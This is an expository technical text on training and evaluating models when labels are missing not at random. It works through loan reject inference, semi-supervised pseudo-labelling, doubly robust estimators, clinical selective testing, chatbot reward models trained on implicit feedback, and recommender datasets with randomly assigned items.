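Suppose the bank in the loan example adds every prediction that is at least 90% certain to its training data. The model trained only on labelled applicants gives each of the 340 rejected applicants a 90.9% chance of repaying, so all 340 are added as repayers. The next model learns a default rate of 60/1,000, or 6%, which is further from the true 20% than the original 9.1%. Further rounds change nothing, because the model now gives each of them a 94% chance of repaying. The extra error comes from treating a probable outcome as certain. If the bank had instead counted each rejected applicant as 9.1% of a defaulter,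 the estimate would have stayed at 9.1%.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed the same effect with photographs. People are more willing to tag a Chihuahua than a leatherback turtle, so popular classes get more labels. To imitate this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 5,000 for training in each of ten classes. They kept 50 labels in the first class and progressively fewer in the others, down to one in the tenth, for a total of about 140.

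The researchers then trained FixMatch, a widely used method that accepts a pseudo-label only when the model is more than 95% confident. Its average confidence was above 95% for the popular classes and below 5% for the rare ones, so it added pseudo-labels mainly for classes that already had the most labels. It classified 65.6% of test images correctly. FixMatch's developers had reported 88.6% with only 40 labels, spread evenly over the classes.

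Using pseudo-labels can give worse results than ignoring the unlabelled data. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, compared FixMatch with a model trained only on labelled images. When the classes with the most labels were the rarest among the unlabelled images, FixMatch scored 59.9% and the labelled-only model 63.1%. When all classes were equally common among the unlabelled images, FixMatch did better, with 67.6% against 63.3%.

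### A correction for labels that depend on the class

Hu and colleagues corrected FixMatch by assuming that only the class affects whether an image has a label. Labelled turtles then look like unlabelled turtles, which is also what Sportisse and colleagues assumed for their test of MNAR. Their correction has two parts. In training on the labelled images, it replaces log P(y|x) with

log P(y|x) − log P(y)

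where P(y) is a running average of the model's own predictions. This stops the model from favouring a class merely because it has many labels. The second part lowers the confidence that a pseudo-label needs if its class is rare:

threshold = 0.95 × (P(class) / P(most common class))^β

For example, with β = 0.5, a class that the model predicts a tenth as often as the most common class needs a confidence of only 30%.

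The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly when the most popular class had 50 labels and the rarest had one.

| Dataset | FixMatch | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 65.6 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 50.5 | 59.5 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 47.2 | 70.3 |
| mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 23.6 | 29.1 |

On CIFAR-10, either part alone raised accuracy to at least 88%. Giving more weight to labelled images from rare classes, a standard remedy for unbalanced data, raised accuracy to only 66.0%.

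These are large gains, but the rule created the easiest kind of MNAR to correct. If only the class affects labelling, selection shifts the log-odds by a constant, and researchers can estimate that constant by using the unlabelled images to work out how common each class really is. The correction would not remove a bias that varies with x, such as the bias that arises when a loan officer chooses carefully only among weak applicants.

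### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of the labelling. To estimate how common an outcome is, it takes the average over all cases of

m(x) + (S/π) × (Y − m(x))

where m(x) is the predicted probability and π is the estimated chance that the case has a label. An unlabelled case contributes only its prediction. A labelled case also contributes the error of its prediction, multiplied by 1/π so that it stands in for similar cases without labels.

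When labels are missing at random (MAR), the estimate is right if either the model of labelling chances or the model that predicts labels is right. If the labelling chances are right, the weighted errors correct for mistakes in the predictions. If the predictions are right, the errors among labelled cases average zero at every x, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

The second protection fails under MNAR. The table applies the formula to the loan example, in which the officer approved 30% of the 200 future defaulters and 75% of the 800 future repayers.

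| | Defaulters predicted | Correction | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction (9.1%), right labelling chances (30% and 75%) | 91 | +109 | 20% |
| Right prediction (20%), wrong labelling chances (66% for everyone) | 200 | −109 | 9.1% |

In the second row, the formula replaces a correct prediction with the biased rate among approved applicants. Pham and colleagues write that either a correct outcome model or correct labelling chances is enough, although labelling in their setting depends on the class. The second row is a counterexample. For a yes-or-no outcome with a correct prediction P, the error at a given x is

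P × (1 − P) × (k₁ − k₀)

where k₁ is the true chance of a label divided by the assumed chance for positive cases, and k₀ is the same ratio for negative cases. In the example this is 0.16 × (0.45 − 1.14), or −0.109. The error nearly vanishes when P is close to 0 or 1, as it is for most photographs, since the image usually settles the class. Whether someone will default is much less certain, so a lender would not have that protection.

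Pham and colleagues use the formula only to estimate the mix of classes among the unlabelled images. They then pass that estimate to an existing method, which uses it while training the final classifier. One method they improve this way is SimPro (2024), which alternates between estimating the classes of unlabelled images and refitting the model.

For CIFAR-10, they kept 500 labels in the largest class and between three and five in the smallest. They then added unlabelled images in five different class mixes. When the unlabelled images had the same mix as the labelled ones, SimPro's own estimate put 7.1% of images in the wrong class overall, and the doubly robust estimate reduced this to 1.7%. But when the middle classes were the most common, the doubly robust estimate increased the error from 7.4% to 9.1%. These figures are for the more unbalanced version of each experiment. On CIFAR-100,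 where each class had far fewer images, the doubly robust estimate was no better overall.

The effect on the classifier was usually small. Accuracy rose in nine of the ten CIFAR-10 settings, but by more than two percentage points in only one, where it rose from 74.4% to 77.8%.

Pham and colleagues also tried the approach of Hu and Sportisse and their colleagues, who put the doubly robust formula into the training loss. When the class mix in the unlabelled data was the reverse of that in the labelled data, this approach reached 67.1% accuracy, against 83.3% for the two-stage method. They attribute the lower accuracy to the rarest classes' very small chances of being labelled. Dividing by such small numbers gives a few images very large weights, which makes training unstable.

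### A few labels and many predictions

Chatbot evaluators often have human ratings for a few answers and automatic ratings for all of them. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, combines the two to estimate the average human rating. It takes the average automatic rating of the unlabelled answers and adds the average of the human rating minus the automatic rating on the labelled ones. This resembles the doubly robust formula when every answer has the same chance of being labelled. The original version therefore requires MCAR, although later versions allow MAR.

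In the loan example, the method gives a default rate of 9.1% regardless of what the model predicts for these applicants. If the model correctly predicts 20% for everyone, the average error among approved applicants is 9.1% − 20%, and adding this to 20% gives 9.1% again. The method assumes the approved applicants are representative, so it counts their lower default rate as model error.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested what happens when the chance of being labelled depends on the outcome. Their data covered house prices, income, lights visible at night and road length at 46,418 locations, with predictions from satellite images for all four. They made houses priced above the 60th or 80th percentile 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be labelled as the rest. With the 80th percentile and a factor of 10, the most expensive fifth of houses would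 make up about 70% of the labelled sample.

The researchers then estimated how price depends on the other three variables, using five versions of prediction-powered inference and an ordinary regression on the labelled houses. Every method gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew with the labelling factor. Some estimates happened to be close to the truth, but no method was reliable. One reason is that houses in poor areas pass the cut-off only if they are unusually expensive for the area. The labelled houses there therefore cost more than typical ones, which distorts the estimated relation between income and price.

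The experiment concerned regression coefficients, not predicted probabilities, but it used real data and a simple rule. It shows that when the labels give a biased measure of the predictions' errors, having many accurate predictions for unlabelled cases doesn't make up for that bias.

### Labels missing where classification is uncertain

Experts may leave a case unlabelled because it is hard to classify. Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026), in *Learning from Uncertainty-Dependent Missing Labels for Semi-Supervised Classification*, model this by making the chance of a missing label depend on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two classes, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 50% and zero when one is certain. The chance of a missing label is

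P(S=0|x) = sigmoid(α₀ + α₁ × entropy(x))

If α₁ is positive, unlabelled cases are concentrated near the boundary between the classes. The pattern of missing labels helps to locate the boundary, so a model that uses this pattern can learn more than it would from the same number of randomly chosen labels.

The entropy is computed from the recorded features, so the rule does not depend on the label once x is known. Wang and colleagues describe it as missing at random (MAR), so their theory does not cover an expert who acts on unrecorded information about the label.

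Their case study may involve such information. It uses 76 colonoscopy videos of growths, each with a laboratory result showing whether the growth needed removal. Seven endoscopists also judged each video, and the researchers kept the laboratory label only where all seven agreed.

| | Needed removal | Did not need removal |
|---|---|---|
| All videos | 55 | 21 |
| All seven endoscopists agreed (labelled) | 31 | 4 |
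| They disagreed (unlabelled) | 24 | 17 |

The growth needed removal in 89% of labelled videos, 72% of all videos and 59% of unlabelled ones. This difference is compatible with MAR if the model's features explain it. But the model received only four numerical features from each video, while the endoscopists saw the growth itself. If their agreement also depended on something else they saw that was related to the laboratory result, the labels were MNAR.

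The best model of the missing labels had an average error rate of 13.3%, compared with 17.8% for a standard model trained with all the laboratory labels. With 76 videos, that difference is three or four cases. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same 35 labels that ignores why the others were missing, so it does not show how much the missingness pattern contributed.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

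Hospital records often count untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studied the effects of this practice when doctors test one group more readily than another.

The method trains a model on tested patients and uses it to predict risk for everyone else. It then refits the model to all patients and repeats the process. During refitting, a penalty lowers the predictions for untested patients, most strongly for those whose features and group made a test likely. The penalty is meant to offset the inflated risk that a naive model gives to heavily tested groups.

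The researchers simulated 20,000 patients for training and another 20,000 for evaluation. Each patient had two features and belonged to one of two groups. In one main setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients for the disease. One group had half the disease rate of the other but was twice as likely to be tested. The table shows the AUC for predicting true disease status under a range of assumed relations between the features and the disease.

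| | Median AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Untested patients counted as healthy | 0.657 | not stated |
| Tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Chang and Wiens's method | 0.787 | 0.768 |

Training on tested patients alone gave the best typical result. This fits the theory, because the labels were missing at random (MAR). Testing depended only on recorded features and group, and group had no effect on disease once the features were known. But the sharp testing rule left some kinds of patients almost untested, and a model trained on the rest sometimes extrapolated badly. The new method was more consistent and ranked patients about equally well in both groups.

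The penalty can lower a predicted risk that was already correct, so the method is better for ranking than for estimating probabilities. Chang and Wiens therefore evaluated it by the AUC and by differences between groups.

They also used the records of 5,301 intensive-care patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. About 90% of the patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them. Their rules for hiding labels imitated doctors who decide whom to test from a few warning signs. In one main setting, the method reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every label. A model trained on the records of only one racial group had a median AUC of 0.342, worse than guessing. As in the simulation, the rules used only recorded information.

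### Adding a hidden cause

*Beyond the Training Distribution* uses selectively labelled data from one population to estimate how well a fixed model will perform in another. Its doubly robust formula corrects for both the selection and the difference between the populations. The researchers simulated outcomes and labels for real intensive-care patients. When labelling depended only on recorded features, so MAR held, this estimate was the least biased of the four they compared in the new hospitals. The paper also directly tests what happens when MAR fails.

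For a further test on artificial data, they added a hidden variable U. A higher U raised the outcome and made a label less likely:

P(S=1|x,U) = 0.005 + 0.99 × sigmoid(−α·x − cU)

Y = (the part that depends on x) + cU + noise

When c is 0, the labels are MAR. As c increased, all four estimates became more biased. The doubly robust estimate and a simpler weighted one did best while c was small or moderate, but both eventually failed too. Using the recorded features more carefully therefore made the estimates somewhat more tolerant of hidden selection. The experiment cannot show how much hidden selection they would tolerate in a hospital, because c has no obvious equivalent there.

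The same researchers also analysed real intensive-care data, in which doctors had decided which blood tests to order. The four estimates of a model's error sometimes differed substantially. Unlike with the simulated labels, the researchers could not tell which estimate was closest to the true error, because nobody knew the results of the tests that doctors had not ordered.

### Reward models trained on clicks and copies

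Developers train chatbots using a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Reward models usually learn from explicit ratings, which are expensive to collect. Clicks, copies and upvotes cost almost nothing to collect, but users provide them selectively.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method for such data. They assume that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore have disliked it, or liked it but had no reason to copy it. For example, people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy part of a casual conversation.

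ImplicitRM estimates two quantities from the prompt and the answer: the probability p that the user likes the answer, and the probability t that they are inclined to act. The second is the propensity. If the user did not copy the answer, the probability that they nevertheless liked it is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose a factual answer and a casual reply each have an 80% chance of pleasing the user (p), but a pleased user has a 90% chance of copying the factual answer and only a 5% chance of copying the casual reply (t). If the user copies neither, the method estimates a 29% chance that the factual answer pleased the user and a 79% chance that the casual reply did. It trains the reward model on these probabilities instead of counting both responses as failures.

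The probabilities p and t are hard to estimate because the logs record only how often people copy an answer, which depends on the product pt. A copying rate of 10% could come from an answer that 20% of users like and 50% are inclined to act on, or from one that 50% like and 20% are inclined to act on. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of liking and acting are correct, but the proof does not show that those probabilities can be estimated from the logs.

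Even a correct average propensity does not account for a hidden cause of feedback, because the formula assumes that liking an answer and being inclined to act are independent once the prompt and answer are known. This assumption can fail if half the people who ask a question are writing a report, the other half are merely curious, and the log does not record this difference even though it affects both whether they like the answer and whether they act.

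| | Like the answer | Inclined to act | Copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Curious | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| All users | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Dividing the copying rate by the correct average propensity gives 37%/50%, so the reward model would estimate that 74% of users like the answer, when only 50% do. CausalRM, another 2026 method for learning from such feedback, also relies on a propensity correction. Any propensity calculated from the prompt and answer alone would fail to correct this error. A developer could remove the error by recording the user's purpose, if that were the only hidden cause.

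To test ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues took three public datasets of explicit ratings, converted the ratings to yes or no, and hid many of them. The chance of feedback depended on the true rating, so the labels were missing not at random unless the prompt and answer fully determined the rating. The simulation did not include a feature of the user, such as their purpose, that affects both the rating and the chance of feedback.

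### When a model's decisions produce its next labels

In the experiments described so far, researchers hid labels only once. A bank that retrains its model every year has a further problem, because this year's model influences which applicants will have labels next year. Reject inference can also train the model on its own predictions, as pseudo-labelling does.

In work from 2025 and in *The Illusion of Improvement* (June 2026), Scarone and Baeza-Yates describe reject inference that raises accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of actual positive cases that a model identifies.

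Suppose a bank has 800 strong applicants, of whom 80 would default, and 200 weak ones, of whom 120 would default. It approves all the strong applicants. Among the weak ones, an officer with hidden information approves 12 future defaulters and 40 future repayers. The default rate among weak applicants with labels is 12/52, or 23%, although the true rate for all weak applicants is 60%. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more, so a model trained only on labelled applicants would still lead it to refuse all the weak ones.

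Now the bank tries reject inference. Each of the 148 rejected applicants has a predicted default risk of 23%, so repayment is the more likely outcome, and the bank records all of them as repayers. The recorded default rate for weak applicants falls to 12/200, or 6%, and the retrained model accepts everyone.

| | Labelled-only model | After reject inference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the bank measures | 86% | 91% |
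| True accuracy, all applicants | 84% | 80% |
| True recall of defaulters | 60% | 0% |

The bank measures an improvement because it now scores the model partly against labels the earlier model supplied. Even true accuracy falls by only four points, because most applicants repay and a model can classify them correctly while missing every defaulter.

If the bank acts on the new model, it will lend to all the weak applicants, and 120 of them will default. These defaults will reveal the mistake but cost the bank a lot of money. The next model will learn the true default rate of 60%, so the bank will refuse the whole group. It will then get no new repayment records for weak applicants, and would have no way to notice if their default rate later fell to 10%.

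## Studies that obtained labels for a random sample

A bank can estimate how many rejected applicants would have defaulted by lending to a random sample of them. In the loan example, an officer approved 660 of 1,000 applicants with the same recorded features and rejected 340. Suppose the bank lends to 50 of the 340, chosen at random, and 21 of them default. Because the sample is random, the bank can conclude that roughly 28% to 56% of all the rejected applicants would default. Adding the 60 defaults among the approved applicants puts the rate for all 1,000 between about 16% and 25%. Without the sample, the bank's records allowed any rate from 6% to 40%. Assuming MAR gave a rate of 9.1%, which the sample rules out.

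Labels for a random sample are the most direct evidence of how much selection distorts a model, because the calculation requires no assumption about how the officer decided.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

In *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003) used records from a credit supplier that occasionally accepted nearly every applicant. They compared a model trained on the applicants the supplier would normally have accepted with one trained on all applicants, and found only a minimal difference in accuracy.

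A working paper by Crook and Banasik (2002), *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, gives detailed figures for the same data, which cover 12,208 people who applied in 1997. An account counted as bad if the supplier passed it to debt recovery within 12 months, and 35% were bad. The supplier would normally have accepted about two-thirds of the applicants. A model trained on that group had an AUC of 0.782 among all applicants, compared with 0.784 for a model trained on everyone. The first model appeared to have an AUC of 0.793 when it was tested only on people the supplier would have accepted.

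Selection probably did so little harm because the supplier followed its scoring rule without exceptions, and the researchers had almost all the variables in that rule. The labels were therefore close to missing at random (MAR). Banasik and Crook add that nearly 30% of the applicants the supplier would normally have accepted turned out bad, so a training set of those applicants already contained many poor risks.

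To imitate a more selective lender, the researchers fitted a stricter rule to 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank 9,668 applicants from England and Wales. They then trained models on the safest fifth, the safest two-fifths and so on.

| Accepted and used for training | AUC, accepted | AUC, all applicants | Correct, accepted | Correct, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 0.865 | 0.782 | 89.3% | 70.2% |
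| Safest two-fifths | 0.825 | 0.793 | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Safest three-fifths | 0.818 | 0.801 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| Safest four-fifths | 0.811 | 0.804 | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Everyone | 0.805 | 0.805 | 73.7% | 73.7% |

A lender that accepted only the safest fifth of applicants would believe that its model classified 89% of all applicants correctly, when the true figure was 70%. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been just as accurate for the safest fifth, 89% of whom repaid, and 67% accurate for all applicants.

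Most of the lost accuracy came from a poorly chosen cut-off. The researchers set it so that the model predicted as many bad accounts as the training data contained. But the training data covered only the safest fifth of applicants, of whom 11% were bad, compared with 33% of all applicants, so the model accepted too many bad applicants. When the researchers changed only the cut-off, to match the true overall rate, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.6%. This closed about two-thirds of the gap with a model trained on all applicants, which reached 73.7%. A lender can estimate the overall rate from a small random sample.

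Weighting the accepted applicants to resemble the whole population made predictions worse. For the safest fifth, it lowered the AUC among all applicants from 0.782 to 0.737. Banasik and Crook later reran the experiment and showed why. The weights made 37 accepted applicants, whose features had made acceptance very unlikely, represent 4,641 people. Only 6 of the 37 (16%) were bad, compared with 39% of all rejected applicants, so the 37 were a poor guide to the people they represented.

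The stricter rule also used four variables that were not in the default model, including the time since an applicant's last county court judgment, so these labels may have been MNAR. Banasik and Crook tried a Heckman-type correction, the bivariate probit. For the safest fifth, the AUC rose from 0.7842 to 0.7844, and the estimated correlation between the hidden causes of acceptance and default was close to zero. But this is a weak test of the method, because the acceptance equation included every variable the rule had used, so there was little hidden selection to correct. The four variables were also doubtful selection instruments, since a recent court judgment probably predicts default.

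Selection can do more harm in other settings. *The impact of a sample bias on consumer credit scoring performance* used data from a mail-order company that sold on credit and found that sample bias had a significant effect on both predictive performance and profit.

### Random approvals at Monedo

Kozodoi and colleagues worked with Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. The company also supplied 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, and every application had 2,409 features. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind. Of the loans approved in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

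The supplied records can't have contained accepted and rejected applicants in their true proportions. In them, 69% of applicants were accepted, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall bad rate would have been 58%, below the actual 66%. Rejected applicants are probably under-represented, since Kozodoi and colleagues give Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20–40%. At those acceptance rates, an overall bad rate of 66% implies a rate of 73–84% among rejected applicants.

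The researchers first asked how well a lender that had no random loans could have predicted a model's performance on them. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight. The last column concerns the bad rate a lender would get by accepting the 20–40% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Method of evaluation | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate |
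|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Accepted applicants, reweighted | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | not available | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

An error of 0.123 is large for an AUC. Bayesian evaluation, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, reduced it by about nine-tenths.

### How Bayesian evaluation works

Bayesian evaluation tests a model on accepted and rejected applicants together. Each rejected applicant gets a prior probability of default, such as the score the lender used to decide. The method uses these probabilities to draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant, calculates the AUC or another measure on all applicants, and repeats this until the average settles.

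Bayesian evaluation restores the right mix of applicants, provided the test data contain accepted and rejected people in their true proportions. Its random draws also avoid the error in pseudo-labelling, which treats probable outcomes as certain. But the method can't correct a prior that is wrong because of hidden information. If the bank in the loan example uses the 9.1% predicted by its labelled-only model as the prior, Bayesian evaluation gives that model a Brier score of 0.083, the same as its score among approved applicants, when the true score is 0.172. With a prior of 41%, the actual default rate among the rejected, it would give the right score.

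Kozodoi and colleagues used simulations to test how much a poor prior matters. They corrupted the prior by flipping some labels at random or shifting the overall level. Even with a badly corrupted prior, the estimates were closer to the truth than estimates based only on accepted applicants.

### Does reject inference improve the model?

Kozodoi and colleagues then used the random loans to compare ways of training a model. Their own method, bias-aware self-learning, is a cautious form of pseudo-labelling. It sets aside rejected applicants who look very unlike the accepted ones, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who look almost the same, because they would add little. A logistic regression labels only the cases with the most confident predictions, and the method adds extra bad loans because rejected applicants default more often. A more flexible model then trains on the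 enlarged data. The process stops when performance, measured by Bayesian evaluation, no longer improves.

| Training method | AUC | Brier score | Bad rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants counted as bad | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 0.212 | 30.2% |
| Rejected applicants ignored | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 0.183 | 23.8% |
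| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

The bivariate probit may have done badly because it works poorly with thousands of noisy features. The two-step version, which used a more flexible model for default, did about as well as ignoring the rejected applicants.

The best method raised the AUC by 0.018, far less than the 0.123 by which a lender would misjudge its model's AUC if it tested only on accepted applicants. In the Edinburgh data, too, selection harmed the estimate of a model's performance more than the model itself. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training adds $2.97 to the profit on a $375 loan and better evaluation adds $29.27. The $29.27 looks too high, because their largest estimated gain from better evaluation is 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. Even $21 is more than the gain from better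 training.

Poor evaluation can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained one type of model with many settings. The rank correlation between a version's AUC among accepted applicants and its AUC in a random sample was 0.013, so picking the version that did best on accepted applicants was little better than picking one at random. The versions may have differed little in quality, which would lower the correlation, but lenders routinely choose between versions by comparing their performance on accepted applicants.

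For lenders without a random sample, the 2019 paper also proposed a substitute called the "kickout" measure, which compares the applicants a model would accept before and after reject inference. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* proposes a newer reject-inference method and reports a trade-off between AUC and kickout. Outcomes from loans granted at random would show which measure a lender should trust.

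### Automated approval and overridden decisions

Monedo approved loans automatically, so its labels were probably close to MAR. Its random loans show how much damage selection on recorded features can do, mainly by making the test data unrepresentative. They provide little evidence about lenders whose officers act on what they notice in an interview, and the methods that did well at Monedo might do worse for such lenders.

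A lender could in principle also use a random sample to measure hidden selection, by comparing the default rates of random and ordinary loans to people with the same features. But Kozodoi and colleagues had 2,409 features and 1,967 random loans, so hardly any two applicants were alike, and they considered it infeasible to estimate how strongly MNAR the labels were.

The researchers used simulations to study labels missing at random (MAR) separately from labels missing not at random. A simulated bank approved applicants with a model, observed who repaid, retrained the model and repeated this 500 times. When labels were MAR, testing the model on accepted applicants gave an estimated bad rate of 1.4% among the loans it would approve, while the true rate was 21%. A gap this large can arise without hidden information because the safest 30% of applicants who have already passed a screening are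 much safer than the safest 30% of all applicants. Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error from 0.201 to 0.093. Training on accepted applicants alone raised the true bad rate by about six percentage points, and bias-aware self-learning reversed about a quarter of that increase.

To make the labels missing not at random, the researchers generated three features and gave the model only two. The bank then overrode a share of its model's decisions by replacing the accepted applicants who had the lowest values of the third feature. A Heckman-type model did very badly when the bank overrode few decisions, and it did better than bias-aware self-learning only when the bank overrode more than about 20% of them (25% in the paper's discussion).

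Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the close link between acceptance and default when a bank follows an accurate model. Acceptance then depends almost entirely on predicted risk, so the correction term is hard to distinguish from the effects of the features. There is also little hidden selection, so trying to correct it mostly adds error. Overrides weaken the link between acceptance and predicted risk and create the hidden selection that the method is designed to correct. Bayesian evaluation became less accurate as overrides increased but remained better than testing on accepted applicants.

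### Songs people chose to rate and songs assigned at random

Recommendation systems provide stronger evidence of MNAR, because users decide what to rate. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012; first presented in 2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. Their main analysis covered 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten of the songs while using the service normally.

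High ratings were far less common for the random songs. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings for 400 of these users to estimate how likely a song was to have an ordinary rating, given the number of stars the user would give it.

| Stars the user would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an ordinary rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star song was 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song. By the odds formula, the odds of five stars against one star are 16 times too high in ordinary ratings.

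LaunchCast causes part of this difference by playing songs that match users' earlier ratings. A model with enough information about each user might explain that part, so Marlin and colleagues do not treat the different distributions as conclusive proof of MNAR. About 65% of the people they surveyed said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it, and 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 37% for songs they feel neutral about. In about 1,700 cases, the same person rated the same song in both ordinary use and the survey. These ratings agreed well, so people had not become harsher judges in the survey.

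The researchers then trained a model on about 218,000 ordinary ratings and tested it on random songs. When the model assumed MAR, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. The error fell to 0.71 when the model used the labelling chances in the table, which had been estimated with the help of about 4,000 random ratings, ten from each of the 400 users. When the model had to learn those chances from the ordinary ratings, it improved much less, even when it started from the table's values, because it tended to treat almost every missing rating as two stars.

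Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested several models on songs that users had chosen to rate and on randomly selected songs. On the user-selected songs, a model that assumed ratings were missing at random predicted significantly better than two versions that allowed a rating's value to affect whether it was observed. Both of those versions did significantly better on the random songs, so a developer who tested only on user-selected songs would have chosen the wrong model.

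Although the songs were chosen at random, the listeners had volunteered by clicking a link, so they were not a random sample. The 1,000 songs also all had at least 500 existing ratings, so the results may not hold for obscure music.

### Larger datasets of random recommendations

Other researchers have since published similar data. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, list the main collections, including their own.

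| Dataset | Users | Items | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo R3 (songs) | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 |
| Coat (coats) | 290 | 300 | 4,640 |
| Open Bandit (online shop) | not identified | 80 | 2,691,861 |
| KuaiRand (short videos) | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 |

Yahoo R3 comes from the LaunchCast study. The survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that test results on Yahoo R3 and Coat vary a lot by chance, because the datasets have only 10 and 16 random items per user, respectively. KuaiRand, which is much larger, comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks in 2022, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one, without telling users. Gao and colleagues began with more than 200,000 users but kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, so the data over-represent heavy users.

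Papers often use a fifth dataset, KuaiRec, in the same way. It has almost complete feedback from 1,411 users on 3,327 videos. But *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2025) points out that these users and videos are a dense subset of a larger dataset, not a random sample. Gao and colleagues suspect that this subset favours popular videos.

Even random labels can give misleading results if the test measures the wrong thing. Many papers report Recall@5, the share of the items a user likes that appear in the model's top five. With ten random songs per user, the model picks five of those ten, whereas a real service picks five from its whole catalogue. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) found that the two versions of the measure can disagree substantially, which casts doubt on earlier conclusions about which correction works best. It proposes finding the score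 an item needs to reach the top five among all candidates, then counting the random items above that score that the user liked. This requires a lot of data. In Yahoo R3, only about 270 of the 54,000 random ratings would be for a song in the model's top five for that user.

Recall is still used. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) reports it for Coat, Yahoo R3 and KuaiRec. The paper also reports the AUC, which does not have this problem because it compares random pairs of items.

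Kuaishou now collects random labels permanently by occasionally inserting a random video at a random place in a user's feed. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two parts, the first trained on ordinary viewing and the second on the random videos. The second part makes the final prediction, and during training it imitates the first only on cases that the first predicts better. In a large live experiment, the system increased long-term engagement and the range of users' interests.

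Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model tuned entirely to random videos may do worse in the app, where most videos have already passed a filter. A random sample of all items is the right standard only if the model will be applied to the whole unfiltered set.

### What random labels cost

A lender can lose most of what it lent on a random loan, whereas a random video takes up only a few seconds of a user's time. At Monedo, the share of loans that went bad was 27 percentage points higher in the random sample than among ordinary loans, which amounts to about 530 extra bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues' profit calculation assumes loans of $375 at 17% interest. If the lender loses half the amount owed, each extra bad loan costs about $220. The sample would then have cost roughly $117,000, or $59 per label, and a random sample of mortgages would cost far more. The loan size and interest rate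 come from the American market, so the estimate for Monedo gives only the order of magnitude.

A lender can reduce the cost of random approval by giving riskier applicants a smaller chance of it. For example, it could randomly approve one in ten of the moderately risky applicants it would otherwise reject and one in fifty of the very risky ones, then weight each loan by ten or fifty, respectively. These weights are valid because the lender set the chances itself, but they make the estimate noisier.

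The number of random loans worth making depends on how many later decisions they will improve. Suppose a bank earns £100 on a repaid loan and loses £300 on a default, and believes a group's default rate is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. The average loan to this group makes £60 if the rate is 10% and loses £140 if it is 60%, so the bank expects to lose £40 on the next loan. If it refuses everyone, it will never learn which rate is right, as in the retraining example. Twenty trial loans would cost £800 on average, and the bank would almost certainly learn the rate from them, since it would expect 2 defaults at 10% and 12 at 60%. It would then lend to later applicants only if the rate is 10%, so each applicant is worth £30 on average (half of £60), and the trial pays for itself after 27 of them.

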